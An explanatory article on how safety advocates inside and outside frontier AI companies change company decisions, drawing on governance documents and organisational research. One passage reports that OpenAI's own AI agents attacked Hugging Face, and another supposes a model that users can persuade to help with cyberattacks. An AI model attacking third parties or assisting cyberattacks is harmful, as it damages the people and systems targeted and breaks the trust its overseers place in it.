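# How safety advocates inside and outside AI companies change company decisions

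## What it means to change an AI company's decision

A few companies train the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind. Many people, including some who work at these companies, think such systems could do severe harm. A model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or act in ways its makers can no longer control. Safety advocates try to make the companies act on that worry. Some are employees who argue their case in meetings. Others test models from outside, sue, protest, talk to reporters or lobby legislators.

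Safety advocates want a company to make a different decision, such as delaying a release, adding staff to a safety team, or refusing a contract. It can be hard to tell whether they succeeded, because companies sometimes announce changes they don't carry out or make changes they would have made anyway.

### Who decides

The chief executive runs the company, and the board of directors appoints and can dismiss them. Below them, research leads choose which ideas to pursue and divide people and chips among projects, so many decisions that matter for safety never reach the chief executive or the board. Several companies have added an officer or a committee for catastrophic risks. How much advocates gain by convincing that officer or committee depends on whether they can make decisions or only give advice.

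OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on releases but does not decide them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rulebook for severe risks, the group reviews the test results and safeguards for a planned release and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, then makes the final decision, including any decision to accept the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without them, so the group cannot "filibuster". Only the board ranks above that leadership. It may reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. When OpenAI made that committee independent in 2024, it named as chair Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony.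 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still refers readers to these arrangements for deployment decisions.

Anthropic has divided the work differently. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which AI capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no financial stake in the company and choose part of its board. The board and the Trust must both approve the company's risk report, but only when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Since April 2026, the Trust may also ask for outside review of these reports, and it approves the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund would also have liked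 a simpler rule requiring the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability.

At other companies, it is less clear who has authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten of the twelve did reasonably well at defining a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. But eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and only G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had a dedicated risk committee at management level. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. For most of the industry, Stelling and colleagues could not establish who has the final say or a veto. They were also scoring documents, and whether a chief executive listens to the safety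 team may matter more than the company's formal structure.

### Where safety can enter

Long before a release, leaders decide how many safety researchers to hire and how much computing power (time on the specialised chips that train and run models) to give them. Computing power is always scarce, and testing safeguards leaves less of it for building the next product. OpenAI's leadership also controls this budget, since the *Preparedness Framework* makes it responsible for resourcing any extra work on safeguards. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, but Williams and Freund point out that it could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment to reach them and did not.

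Training runs come next and can last for months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic reserves the freedom to pause development whenever it sees fit, which is much weaker than a duty to pause. A company's own staff usually get a finished model before customers do, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Outsiders can easily miss internal deployment because the company has not yet released anything for them to protest against.

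The decision to release a model draws the most attention. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. Such a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under the company's rules, the rating called for stronger safeguards, so ratings and the tests behind them are worth arguing over. But by this stage the company has already paid for the training, and it can easily see what each week of delay costs.

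Contracts and lobbying fall outside this sequence. A contract can determine which customers may use a model and for what, what outside evaluators may see, or what departing employees may say. When a company lobbies, it takes positions on laws that would bind it and its rivals. OpenAI promised in 2026 to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Such a promise requires little of the company until a legislature considers a bill to adopt such an approach.

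### How advocates push

*Selling Issues to Top Management* (Dutton and Ashford, 1993) starts from the observation that top managers have limited time and attention. It uses the term "issue selling" for the process that helps determine where that attention goes. Here, the term covers efforts by people below the top of an organisation to get its leaders to notice a problem and act on it. An engineer who takes worrying test results to the head of research and asks for another month of testing is selling an issue.

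An insider change agent is an employee who pushes the organisation towards a social or safety goal outside its core business aims, such as a programmer who organises colleagues against a weapons contract. The line between safety goals and core business aims is unclear at AI companies. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a safety researcher there can fairly claim to be pursuing the company's aims while obstructing its sales.

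Outside pressure is an attempt by people who do not work at the company to change its conduct through the press, protest, law, customers or investors. For example, a charity might ask a state attorney general to block a corporate restructuring.

In a hybrid strategy, insiders and outsiders work on the same decision, whether or not they coordinate. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI until October 2026, coordinated deliberately. He worked with people outside the company on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that humans can still follow what the models are doing. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes this work. They wrote it after OpenAI fired all three. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that the company had accused them of a breach of trust over sensitive information, which they dispute. Whoever is right,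 the episode shows that insiders can lose their jobs over the same conversations with outsiders that make this strategy work.

Advocates of every kind need some leverage, meaning they must be able to hurt the company or withhold something that benefits it. A researcher whom the company could replace within days has very little leverage, however good their argument, but ten researchers with rare skills have leverage if they threaten to leave together.

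The last pair of terms, voice and exit, comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1970 that people in a failing organisation can respond by complaining from within (voice) or by leaving (exit). An employee who learns of a broken safety rule could use voice by reporting it to the board, or exit by resigning over it. Companies provide some channels for voice. Anthropic lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations of its framework. A public resignation combines exit with voice, and people can also use voice after they leave. Korbak and colleagues sent their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies after the company had forced them out. Those bodies include the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend a change of course but cannot order one.

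### A scale of outcomes

"The company responded" can mean almost anything. Five steps separate the possibilities:

1. Leaders notice the problem. It reaches someone with the power to decide, and that person spends time on it.
2. They make a statement, such as a promise, an apology or a signature on an open letter.
3. They write a rule that tells staff what to do in a given situation.
4. They commit money, staff or computing power.
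5. They delay or give up something they wanted, such as a release, a product or a contract.

The fourth and fifth steps are decisions that give up money, time, computing power or a product for the sake of safety. These sacrifices are stronger evidence of change than a statement, which a company can issue without intending to change anything. The order of the steps is only a rough guide, because a chief executive can postpone a launch without writing any rule, and a strict rule may matter more than a small grant.

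Companies can also stall between steps, or slip back. Organisational researchers use the word decoupling for a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice, or between the practice and its intended result. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes what looks like a gap between policy and practice. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In November the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models and research tools. None of them could read the company's internal chat, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. Apollo Research, one of the four, disclosed that if an employee whom OpenAI has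 not approved in advance contacts its assessors, they must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Altman's promise belongs at step two, and the November programme probably reaches step four because it takes up staff time and opens internal systems, though it gives assessors less access than he promised.

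A separate test is whether the change was still in force a year later. Nobody can know this about the embedded assessors before November 2027. For written rules, the test requires checking the text as well as whether the policy still exists, because a document can keep its name while its contents change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, the ninth version in under three years, and one of the rewrites removed the company's promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough.

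### The attribution problem

A company that takes a costly step after advocates demand it might have taken the same step anyway, because of a new law, an accident, a nervous customer or a rival's announcement. This is the attribution problem, and solving it completely would require observing the same company in the same month without the pressure, which is impossible.

Altman's September promise shows how hard it can be to tell what caused a decision. OpenAI's own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the details had alarmed both the field and the public. Anthropic said that it would set up a similar programme, and safety researchers wanted deeper access too. Any one of these could have been enough to prompt the promise, or it may have taken all of them. Credit for written rules is also hard to assign. OpenAI states that it designed its *Frontier Governance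 Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, so an employee who had argued for such a document for years could claim little credit for its appearance in 2026, but might still have shaped its contents. Advocacy often affects the timing or size of a change that would have happened anyway.

The people involved are unreliable sources on whether advocacy changed a decision. Advocates have a reason to claim credit, because their donors and followers like to hear of victories. Executives may prefer to present a concession as their own idea, since admitting that pressure worked invites more of it.

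Timing, internal documents and sworn testimony can all help show what changed a decision. Timing is the easiest to establish. If a company reverses itself two days after a staff petition and nothing else has changed, the petition is a plausible cause. But timing alone is weak evidence, because petitions tend to appear when a subject is already in the news and other people are also pushing for change. Internal documents are better, especially those written before anyone knew the outcome. A March memo showing that leaders were set on a release, together with an April memo recording why they dropped it, would come close to settling the question. OpenAI commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and its employees may request a summary. Outsiders rarely see such documents unless a court, an official inquiry or a leak reveals them. Sworn testimony is useful because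 witnesses who lie risk prosecution, but witnesses also forget things and remember their own role too favorably.

The nearest thing to an experiment is to compare a company that advocates pressed with similar companies that nobody pressed. If an untouched rival makes the same change in the same month, the campaign probably did little. But this comparison is fragile because there are so few frontier companies, and they watch and copy one another. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. A rival that seems to have acted unprompted may be copying the company that advocates pressed, in which case the comparison understates the advocates' influence.

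The known cases cannot show how often advocacy works, even with perfect evidence about each one, because they are not a random sample. A record survives when there has been a disaster, a lawsuit, a leak or a public quarrel. If a research lead quietly delays a training run for two weeks because a colleague is worried, both may soon forget it. The same is true when an engineer raises a doubt, is ignored and lets it drop. Confidentiality agreements hide more cases of both kinds. The documented cases therefore lean towards open conflict and towards methods that leave a public trace, such as protest and resignation. Ordinary persuasion inside a company may succeed more or less often than these cases suggest.

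## What studies of persuasion inside organisations found

Ordinary persuasion leaves few public records, so researchers have mostly studied it by interviewing and surveying employees who tried to persuade their managers. A few have observed such attempts as they happened or staged them in experiments. The settings often have little to do with AI, and include a hospital, a computer chip maker and restaurants. A smaller body of work covers staff who raise ethical problems with technology products.

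### Packaging, allies and timing

In 2001 Dutton, Ashford, O'Neill and Lawrence published a study of issue selling, which means trying to get top managers to pay attention to something. They analysed 82 accounts of successful and failed attempts, given by 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital. The issues were everyday ones, such as an outdated practice, a budget, or the safety of patients and staff. According to *Issue Selling in the Organization* in MIT Sloan Management Review, the managers' tactics fell into three groups.

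Packaging moves are ways of presenting an issue. A manager might write it up as a business plan or tie it to a goal the hospital already has. Involvement moves bring in colleagues or superiors, through a formal committee or a private chat. Process moves concern preparation, channels and timing, such as learning the subject before speaking up and judging when to persist.

To make these moves well, the managers needed three kinds of knowledge about their hospital. Relational knowledge is knowing who has influence, who stands to lose from a change and who listens to whom. Normative knowledge is knowing how people there expect things to happen, for example whether the finance director will read a proposal without figures. Strategic knowledge is knowing what top managers are trying to achieve. All of this takes time to learn, so a new employee starts at a disadvantage.

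The accounts show what managers at one hospital believe works. The managers gave them from memory, and a manager whose proposal went through may credit a good presentation when the chief executive had already decided to approve it.

Howard-Grenville's *Getting In* relied less on memory. She spent nine months as a full-time intern at a large chip manufacturer, which she calls Chipco, and collected emails, minutes and presentations from earlier years. She worked in a group of about a dozen people who wanted the company to consider pollution when it designed new manufacturing processes. About 1,500 process engineers made those decisions, and they had far more power than the group and cared mainly about speed and performance. *Getting In*, a conference paper, follows seven projects one by one. The published version, *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* (2007), covers six years.

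Howard-Grenville sorted the advocates' moves on each project into three types: framing (explaining the issue through data, analogies and realistic expectations), negotiating support, and mobilising resources. She then compared the mix of moves with how participants judged each project.

| Project | Aim | Began | Framing, as share of all moves | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructor | Treat a toxic liquid waste | 1992 | 21% | Failure |
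| Greenhouse | Use less of some greenhouse gases | 1993 | 30% | Failure |
| Recycler | Recycle an acid | 1994 | 37% | Failure |
| Decision Tool | Improve choices between projects | 1997 | 48% | Success |
| Clean Air | Cut hazardous emissions from new equipment | 1997 | 55% | Success |
| Blue Skies | Reduce visible, harmless plumes | 1997 | 67% | Success |
| Capturer | Develop equipment for the Greenhouse project | 1997 | 30% | Failure |

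On Blue Skies, the environmental specialists first argued that people living near the plants disliked the plumes. A manufacturing manager answered that Chipco would get better press by giving the money, $500,000 per plant, to local schools. At the next meeting, the specialists opened instead with a technical fault in the exhaust-cleaning equipment, which was performing at about 50% when it should have been above 90%. They moved the neighbours' complaints to the second page, and the decision-making council eventually agreed on a solution. The council's chair credited a different framing, a comparison with an earlier odour problem that had cost about $11 million to solve.

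Framing may not explain the three successes, because all three projects began in 1997, after Chipco had set environmental goals and given the specialists a formal group. The specialists may have succeeded because they had more authority and experience by then. The Capturer is evidence against that explanation, since it also began in 1997, used little framing and failed, although it also had serious technical problems. Seven projects are too few to separate these causes. In the 2007 paper, Howard-Grenville attributes the change in the group's moves to the assets it had gradually gained and to what it had learned from its earlier attempts.

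On Clean Air, the specialists showed how the emissions problem would limit the factory's output, and within four months Chipco had chosen equipment and shown that it worked. But some of the specialists worried that describing problems in the engineers' terms led the company to solve only the part that fitted those terms.

Advocates often have to persuade people who don't care about the issue for its own sake. In *Pitching for social change*, Wickert and de Bakker studied how managers of corporate social responsibility, who look after a company's social and environmental commitments, deal with such sceptics. According to IÉSEG's *How to sell CSR in large companies*, they interviewed 54 of these managers at German multinationals in 2012 and 2013, then held 45 more interviews. Wickert and de Bakker's *How CSR managers can inspire other leaders to act on sustainability* lists the four tactics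 the managers favoured: building a network of allies, making the subject resonate with colleagues, finding suitable incentives, and benchmarking inside and outside the company. This ranking, too, reflects the sellers' opinion of their own methods. *From seller to broker*, by de Roo, Wickert and colleagues (2025), studied sellers who engage people outside the company to help them win an argument inside it, a form of hybrid strategy.

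### Moral and business arguments

In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) concluded that moral language usually influences managers more than financial arguments do on social issues such as poverty, health care and the environment. Employees tend to believe that financial arguments work best.

Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* describes two surveys and an experiment. One survey asked 141 working adults about times when they had raised a social issue with management. Almost half had done so, and they reported the most success when they had used moral arguments and linked them to the organisation's mission and values. The other survey covered 88 pairs of employees and managers. The employees described their arguments, and the managers rated how persuasive the employees were and whether the organisation had acted. Moral language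 again worked best when it fitted the mission, and both moral language alone and economic language did less well. Mayer, one of the researchers, suggests that a moral argument with no link to the mission can backfire by reminding the manager that the issue has little to do with the organisation's main work. The researchers think combining moral language with the mission works because managers expect to feel guilty if they do nothing.

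In the experiment, by contrast, the economic argument was more persuasive than the moral one. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company and that an employee had proposed a green technology. Mayer says participants may have acted as they thought managers should, by focusing on profit. That could be right, but real executives may also feel obliged to act as they think executives should.

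Neither the surveys nor the experiment is conclusive. The surveys cover real attempts at persuasion, but an employee whose cause already suits the company will find it easier both to mention the mission and to get agreement. The experiment controls the wording, but its participants had no real budget at stake. Mayer's 2016 slides for Ethical Systems, a business-ethics organisation, summarise results from five studies. The business case had no effect, the moral case sometimes helped, and the moral case tied to the mission was the most persuasive. The safest conclusion is that the link to the mission matters more than whether the argument is put in moral or economic terms.

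### What objecting does to the objector

Managers judge the person making an argument as well as the argument itself. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change an accepted policy or practice, from supportive voice, which defends one. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, he began with data from 281 restaurants, where managers gave lower performance ratings to employees who challenged existing policies or practices and higher ratings to those who supported them.

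The restaurant data alone could mean that weaker employees complain more, so Burris ran two experiments. In one, 45 business students and working professionals played managers and read about an employee who spoke up in one of the two ways. They saw the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's idea. In the other, 51 teams of four undergraduates made supply decisions for an imaginary bookshop chain, and team leaders again gave challengers lower ratings and less support. Participants in a role-play risk very little, but their behaviour matched the restaurant data, which makes this result one of the better supported in this literature.

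A good relationship with the boss may not protect an employee who objects. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* describes research on warnings about risk and objections to how a team was working. The researchers expected employees with strong relationships to speak up more and their leaders to listen more, but found neither. This fits poorly with the advice to build alliances, although an ally elsewhere in the company may help in ways that a friendly manager does not.

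Many people weigh the risks of speaking up and say nothing. In a 1997 study, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues asked middle managers what made them willing to raise a strategic issue. The managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. Studies of issue selling therefore examine attempts by people who thought they had some chance of success, so persuasion probably looks more effective in these studies than it would be for everyone with a concern.

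### Small wins and decoupling

An advocate who persuades a manager still faces the difficulty of turning one decision into a lasting change in how the organisation works. In *Catalyzing action on social and environmental challenges*, Heucher, Alt and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on insider change agents, who make local changes in the hope of broader ones. For example, a programmer who gets one team to test for bias may hope that other teams will do the same.

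According to the Erb Institute's *Insider social change agents can spur action on urgent societal issues*, Heucher and colleagues think change is unlikely to make a difference if it stays in one department or consists only of signals from top management. Their article is a review, so it inherits the weaknesses of the studies it draws on. It also leaves open what locks insiders into repeated small wins and when their efforts reach a tipping point, which are important questions for advocates at AI companies. Two of its authors helped write a call for papers on these questions, which the Academy of Management's OMT Division circulated for a 2025 conference.

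Small wins often stall through decoupling, which takes two forms. The first is a gap between policy and practice, as when a head teacher announces a new teaching method but is rarely in the classroom, and the teachers carry on as before. The second is a gap between means and ends, as when teachers follow the new method faithfully but nobody checks whether the children learn more. This second gap is harder to notice because everyone is doing what the policy requires.

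An AI company would have a policy–practice gap if its rules required a safety test before every release and a team skipped it. It would have a means–ends gap if the team ran the test each time but the test could not detect the danger. Both gaps can arise without anyone lying. Means–ends gaps are more common where results are hard to measure, as Bromley and Powell argued in 2012, and prevented catastrophes are especially hard to measure.

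### Ethics staff at technology companies

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues looked for decoupling in the technology industry. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former members of teams responsible for preventing harms such as racial bias in AI products, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands.

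Most of the ethics staff said that colleagues were pleasant and liked the idea of their work. Problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Senior leaders set those dates, and product managers, who coordinate the work on a product, controlled the time and money that a fix would need. Teams often asked for ethical advice only after they had trained a model, when changing it meant rushing to meet the deadline. They were much more receptive to advice at the design stage.

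Another obstacle was that companies rewarded teams for raising measures such as revenue or monthly users. One interviewee, an intern the researchers call James, had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving a risky feature alone than by slowing it down. He saw no one find such proof while he was there. Engineers also wanted a pass mark for fairness and asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The ethics staff often had no answer, since there was no agreed figure in law or research.

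Frequent reorganisations made the work of ethics staff even harder. One intern, James, had three bosses in three months. Each reorganisation could break up the relationships that ethics staff relied on and separate the people who knew what had been tried before. The environmental group at Chipco, by contrast, had years to learn what the company's engineers would accept.

Companies gave their ethics staff little formal authority, so the staff relied on charm, persistence and luck in whom they dealt with. Some dropped moral language. Kate, who had worked at several companies, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. Individuals also bore the risk of speaking up. Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to have to blow the whistle or tell a team to stop a launch, with no protections. Interviewees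 thought the danger was greater for colleagues from marginalised groups.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or legal advice. It is hard to say which way this skews the findings. The researchers also asked ten product managers whether they had heard of an ethics team at their company. Six replied, and only one had. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the interviewees' complaints about working at the edge of the organisation.

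Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management about generative AI. The product managers mostly saw themselves as guardrails who uphold standards their leaders have set, whereas ethics staff and engineers had earlier described them as gatekeepers who decide what ships.

Smith and colleagues found that product managers could take steps that needed few resources on their own, such as reviewing a team's work or protecting private data. Steps that needed more resources, including audits and delaying a product, required incentives from the organisation. Some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely where leaders were committed and the organisation had principles for using AI. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot prove that leaders' commitment caused the difference. Still,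 it suggests that a safety researcher who wants to delay a product may waste time trying to persuade a product manager who lacks the authority to delay it.

### Asking for a two-week delay

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company is testing a model nine days before its release and discovers that users can persuade it to help with cyberattacks. She wants two weeks to strengthen the safeguard against this and test it again, and she has to decide how to ask for the time.

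A safety advocate could say that releasing a model now would be wrong. The surveys by Mayer and colleagues suggest that this will do little by itself, and it may annoy people who think they are behaving responsibly. She would probably do better to point out that the company exists to develop AI safely and has told its customers so.

A business argument would be that one serious attack using the model could cost the company more than two weeks of lost sales. The evidence for this kind of argument is mixed, since economic language did well in Mayer's experiment and poorly in the surveys. She would also face James's problem, because she could only guess at the cost of an attack, while the finance team can put a figure on two lost weeks.

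She can avoid some of this by presenting the flaw as a defect, for example by reporting that the safeguard blocks 70% of the attacks in her test when the team had agreed on 95%. This approach resembles the second Blue Skies presentation and Kate's talk of better products, and it gives engineers a threshold, which they like to have. The drawback, which also worried Chipco's specialists, is that engineers may block the particular attacks in her test within three days and declare the problem solved, while the model remains open to attacks that nobody has tried yet.

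If the company's safety framework requires a working safeguard before release, a safety advocate asking for a delay could present it as following existing policy. In Burris's terms, that turns a challenge into something closer to supportive voice, which managers punish less. Nobody has tested whether this framing works when the request is so unwelcome, and an executive who wants to ship may still see the advocate as an obstacle.

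She then has to choose whom to approach. The hospital managers' accounts suggest bringing in allies before the meeting, and the head of security would be a good one. Smith and colleagues' results suggest taking the request to someone who can move the date. She should not count on her manager's friendship to get the request approved.

Ali and colleagues' interviewees would have told her that nine days before launch is a poor time to start. If she had persuaded the team months earlier to put the test and its pass mark into the release plan, the failed result would now be grounds for a delay, and she would not need the courage to argue for one. A few of those interviewees worked at companies that required assessments at the start of a project, and they generally liked them.

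Combining these findings, she might tell the executive in charge, "The safeguard fails the standard we set in March. The head of security agrees that it needs fourteen days, and here is the plan for each day." No study has tested this combination. It is a reasonable guess based on separate findings, most of them about much smaller favours.

### How well the findings fit AI companies

The main reason to doubt that these techniques would work for AI safety is the size of the request. Chipco's specialists wanted cleaner manufacturing, and their greatest success came when solving the pollution problem also let the company introduce new equipment that the engineers wanted. A safety researcher who asks for a delay is asking the company to hold back its main product, perhaps while a rival prepares to release one. *Selling Issues with Solutions*, a study of social issues in for-profit companies,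 deals with causes that diverge from a company's "dominant logic", roughly its shared idea of what the business is for. Its premise is that how people can sell an issue depends on the kind of issue it is. If so, techniques that won money for a recycling scheme may not persuade a company to delay a launch.

Most of the studies also used a low standard for success. Mayer and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the manager gave the issue attention, time, money or other resources. Those are real gains, but a company can fund a small safety project and still release every model on schedule. In 1986, engineers at the rocket manufacturer Thiokol asked for a delay to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger and lost the argument, although they had technical evidence.

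In some ways AI safety staff are better placed than the people in these studies. Chipco's environmental specialists had to show engineers that they understood chipmaking, whereas many safety researchers have the same training as the people who build the models. Several AI companies have also made safety part of their stated mission, so staff can easily make the link to mission that Mayer and colleagues found so useful. That link may help less than it seems to, because an executive who believes that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead can cite the same mission as a reason to release quickly.

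Ali and colleagues' study is closer to the subject, but their interviewees mainly dealt with fairness, and none of the findings concerns a model that might help someone attack a power grid. Leaders might take that danger more seriously than bias in an advertising system, but they might also dismiss it more easily, because no such attack has happened yet, while biased results can already be counted.

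The studies can help advocates persuade managers, but they offer no way to penalise a manager who ignores them. Smith and colleagues note that, in earlier research, organisations usually brought practice back into line with policy when senior managers committed to it or when outsiders such as regulators, auditors and the public held the organisation to account. Safety staff can try to persuade senior managers to commit, but outside accountability requires people who do not report to the chief executive.

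## What studies of outside pressure on companies found

Campaigners outside a company can worry its investors, embarrass its staff or delay its permits, even though they cannot book a meeting with its head of research and its managers have no duty to answer them. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of pressure in boycotts, street protests and environmental campaigns. None of the studies below concerns AI.

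### Which boycotts win concessions

The success of a boycott is fairly easy to measure, because boycotters usually state a demand and the company either meets it or doesn't. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied why some boycotted companies concede. According to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, he used boycotts of large listed companies that five American newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies, 53 (37%) conceded. But Scholars Strategy Network's *Brayden King*, a profile of the researcher, gives 25% for the same study, and King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, gives "at least a quarter" for prominent boycotts. Even a quarter is probably too high for boycotts in general, because the sample included only those that newspapers reported.

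Companies conceded more often when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputations had recently fallen. An earlier drop in sales made no significant difference. King concluded that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation. That is plausible, although journalists may also cover a boycott more when the company already looks likely to concede.

Accounting researcher Danye Wang used store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020 to study how customers reacted to bad publicity. According to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave with more social consciousness*, consumer campaigns rarely succeeded, and Wang thinks shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power. A boycott can also provoke a "buycott", in which people who agree with the company buy more from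 it. Marketing professor Anna Tuchman says in Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line* that buycotts have become more common.

A company that fears for its reputation may try to repair it without changing the practice that drew criticism. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television shows it considered indecent, and after two months the company ran newspaper advertisements defending its commitment to traditional values. Toyota went further in 2001, after Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition objected to an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. It withdrew the advertisement, which cost it little, and announced a 35% increase in its minority-spending budget. King and Mary-Hunter McDonnell found in 2013 that companies made more public claims about their good works after a boycott, especially if they had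 a good reputation to protect. Those claims are statements, the second step on the scale of outcomes, and a campaigner could easily mistake them for a victory.

According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, King has also suggested that companies might do better to "wait it out" because so many campaigns now compete for the public's attention.

### Protest and share prices

Share prices are another measure of pressure, since they react within days and investors have money at stake. King and Sarah Soule used them in a 2007 study of 342 protests against listed companies, all reported in the New York Times between 1962 and 1990. For each protest, they estimated how the company's share price would normally have moved with the market and compared that with how it actually moved. They added up the differences from twenty trading days before the protest to five days after, starting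 early because news of a protest often gets out beforehand.

Shares in companies that faced protests did about 1% worse than expected on average. But some of the companies had also announced layoffs, lawsuits or new products in the same weeks. When King and Soule removed those cases, 274 protests remained and the average shortfall was 0.4%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a paper loss of $40 million, which may be temporary.

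The subject of the protest mattered more than its size. Stock returns were about 4 percentage points lower when protests concerned labour issues than when they concerned other subjects, and about 5.5 points lower when they concerned consumer issues. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the New York Times was associated with returns a further 0.1 points lower. The number of protesters, the number of groups behind them and the presence of a boycott had no clear effect. Returns fell less for companies that the newspaper had already covered heavily, perhaps because investors had less to learn about them.

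King and Soule measured how investors reacted and did not check whether the companies changed anything. Their results are still a warning for AI safety advocates, who mostly complain about danger to the public. Such danger is not a consumer issue, and it becomes a labour issue only if the company's own researchers threaten to leave over it.

In a 2011 article, King also found that public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought boycotts more national coverage but had no direct effect on share prices. Large companies were vulnerable to both media coverage and falling share prices. A highly ranked reputation protected a company's shares at first, but it also drew more coverage.

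### Which demands companies meet

The same demand can succeed or fail depending on who makes it and which company receives it. Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, studied more than 600 actions by secondary stakeholders, which are groups, such as activists, that have no direct business with the company. They built on an older theory that managers pay attention to a group when it can hurt or help the company (power), others accept its claim as proper (legitimacy), and the claim cannot wait (urgency).

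Eesley and Lenox argued that these qualities depend on the combination of group, request and company. A neighbourhood association may have a great deal of power over a local restaurant but none over an oil company. They also judged a group's importance by what companies did in response, which is a better test than asking managers whom they listen to.

*What drives firm response to stakeholders*, a short research brief from Boston College, reports that companies have responded more to groups with greater financial assets and to requests on issues the public seems to consider legitimate. Companies were also more likely to agree when a group had targeted several of them at once. This last finding could matter in a competitive industry, where an executive may refuse a safety measure mainly because rivals would not have to adopt it.

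Rich groups may win more often partly because they can afford to research which fights are winnable. Campaigners choose their targets, so their success rate reflects those choices as well as their strength. To account for both, Lenox and Eesley (2009) built a model of an activist campaign in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* and tested it on American environmental campaigns from 1988 to 2003.

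### How outside pressure reaches insiders

Outsiders can change a decision without persuading any of the people who make it. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) studied how the movement against genetic engineering in Germany in the 1980s affected six drug companies. They used 295 newspaper articles, company documents, television footage and interviews with 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists.

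The German movement against genetic engineering lost by most measures. Executives rejected its arguments and fought them in public, consumers accepted genetically engineered drugs made abroad, and the law that parliament passed in 1990 allowed much of what the activists opposed. But Hoechst, one of the largest companies and an early leader in the field, left a $37 million plant in Frankfurt idle, and in 1988 its board decided to make future biotechnology investments outside Germany.

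Weber and colleagues attribute this to the protests' effect on people inside the companies. Every large project needed a champion, and championing biotechnology became embarrassing. A former head of research recalled that some scientists didn't tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticise them. Executives who might have promoted the technology had other projects to protect and did not want a reputation for attracting trouble.

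The protests also helped the champions' rivals. Chemists whose skills the new methods threatened could cite public safety fears whether or not they believed the activists, and so could heads of chemical divisions who wanted the money for themselves.

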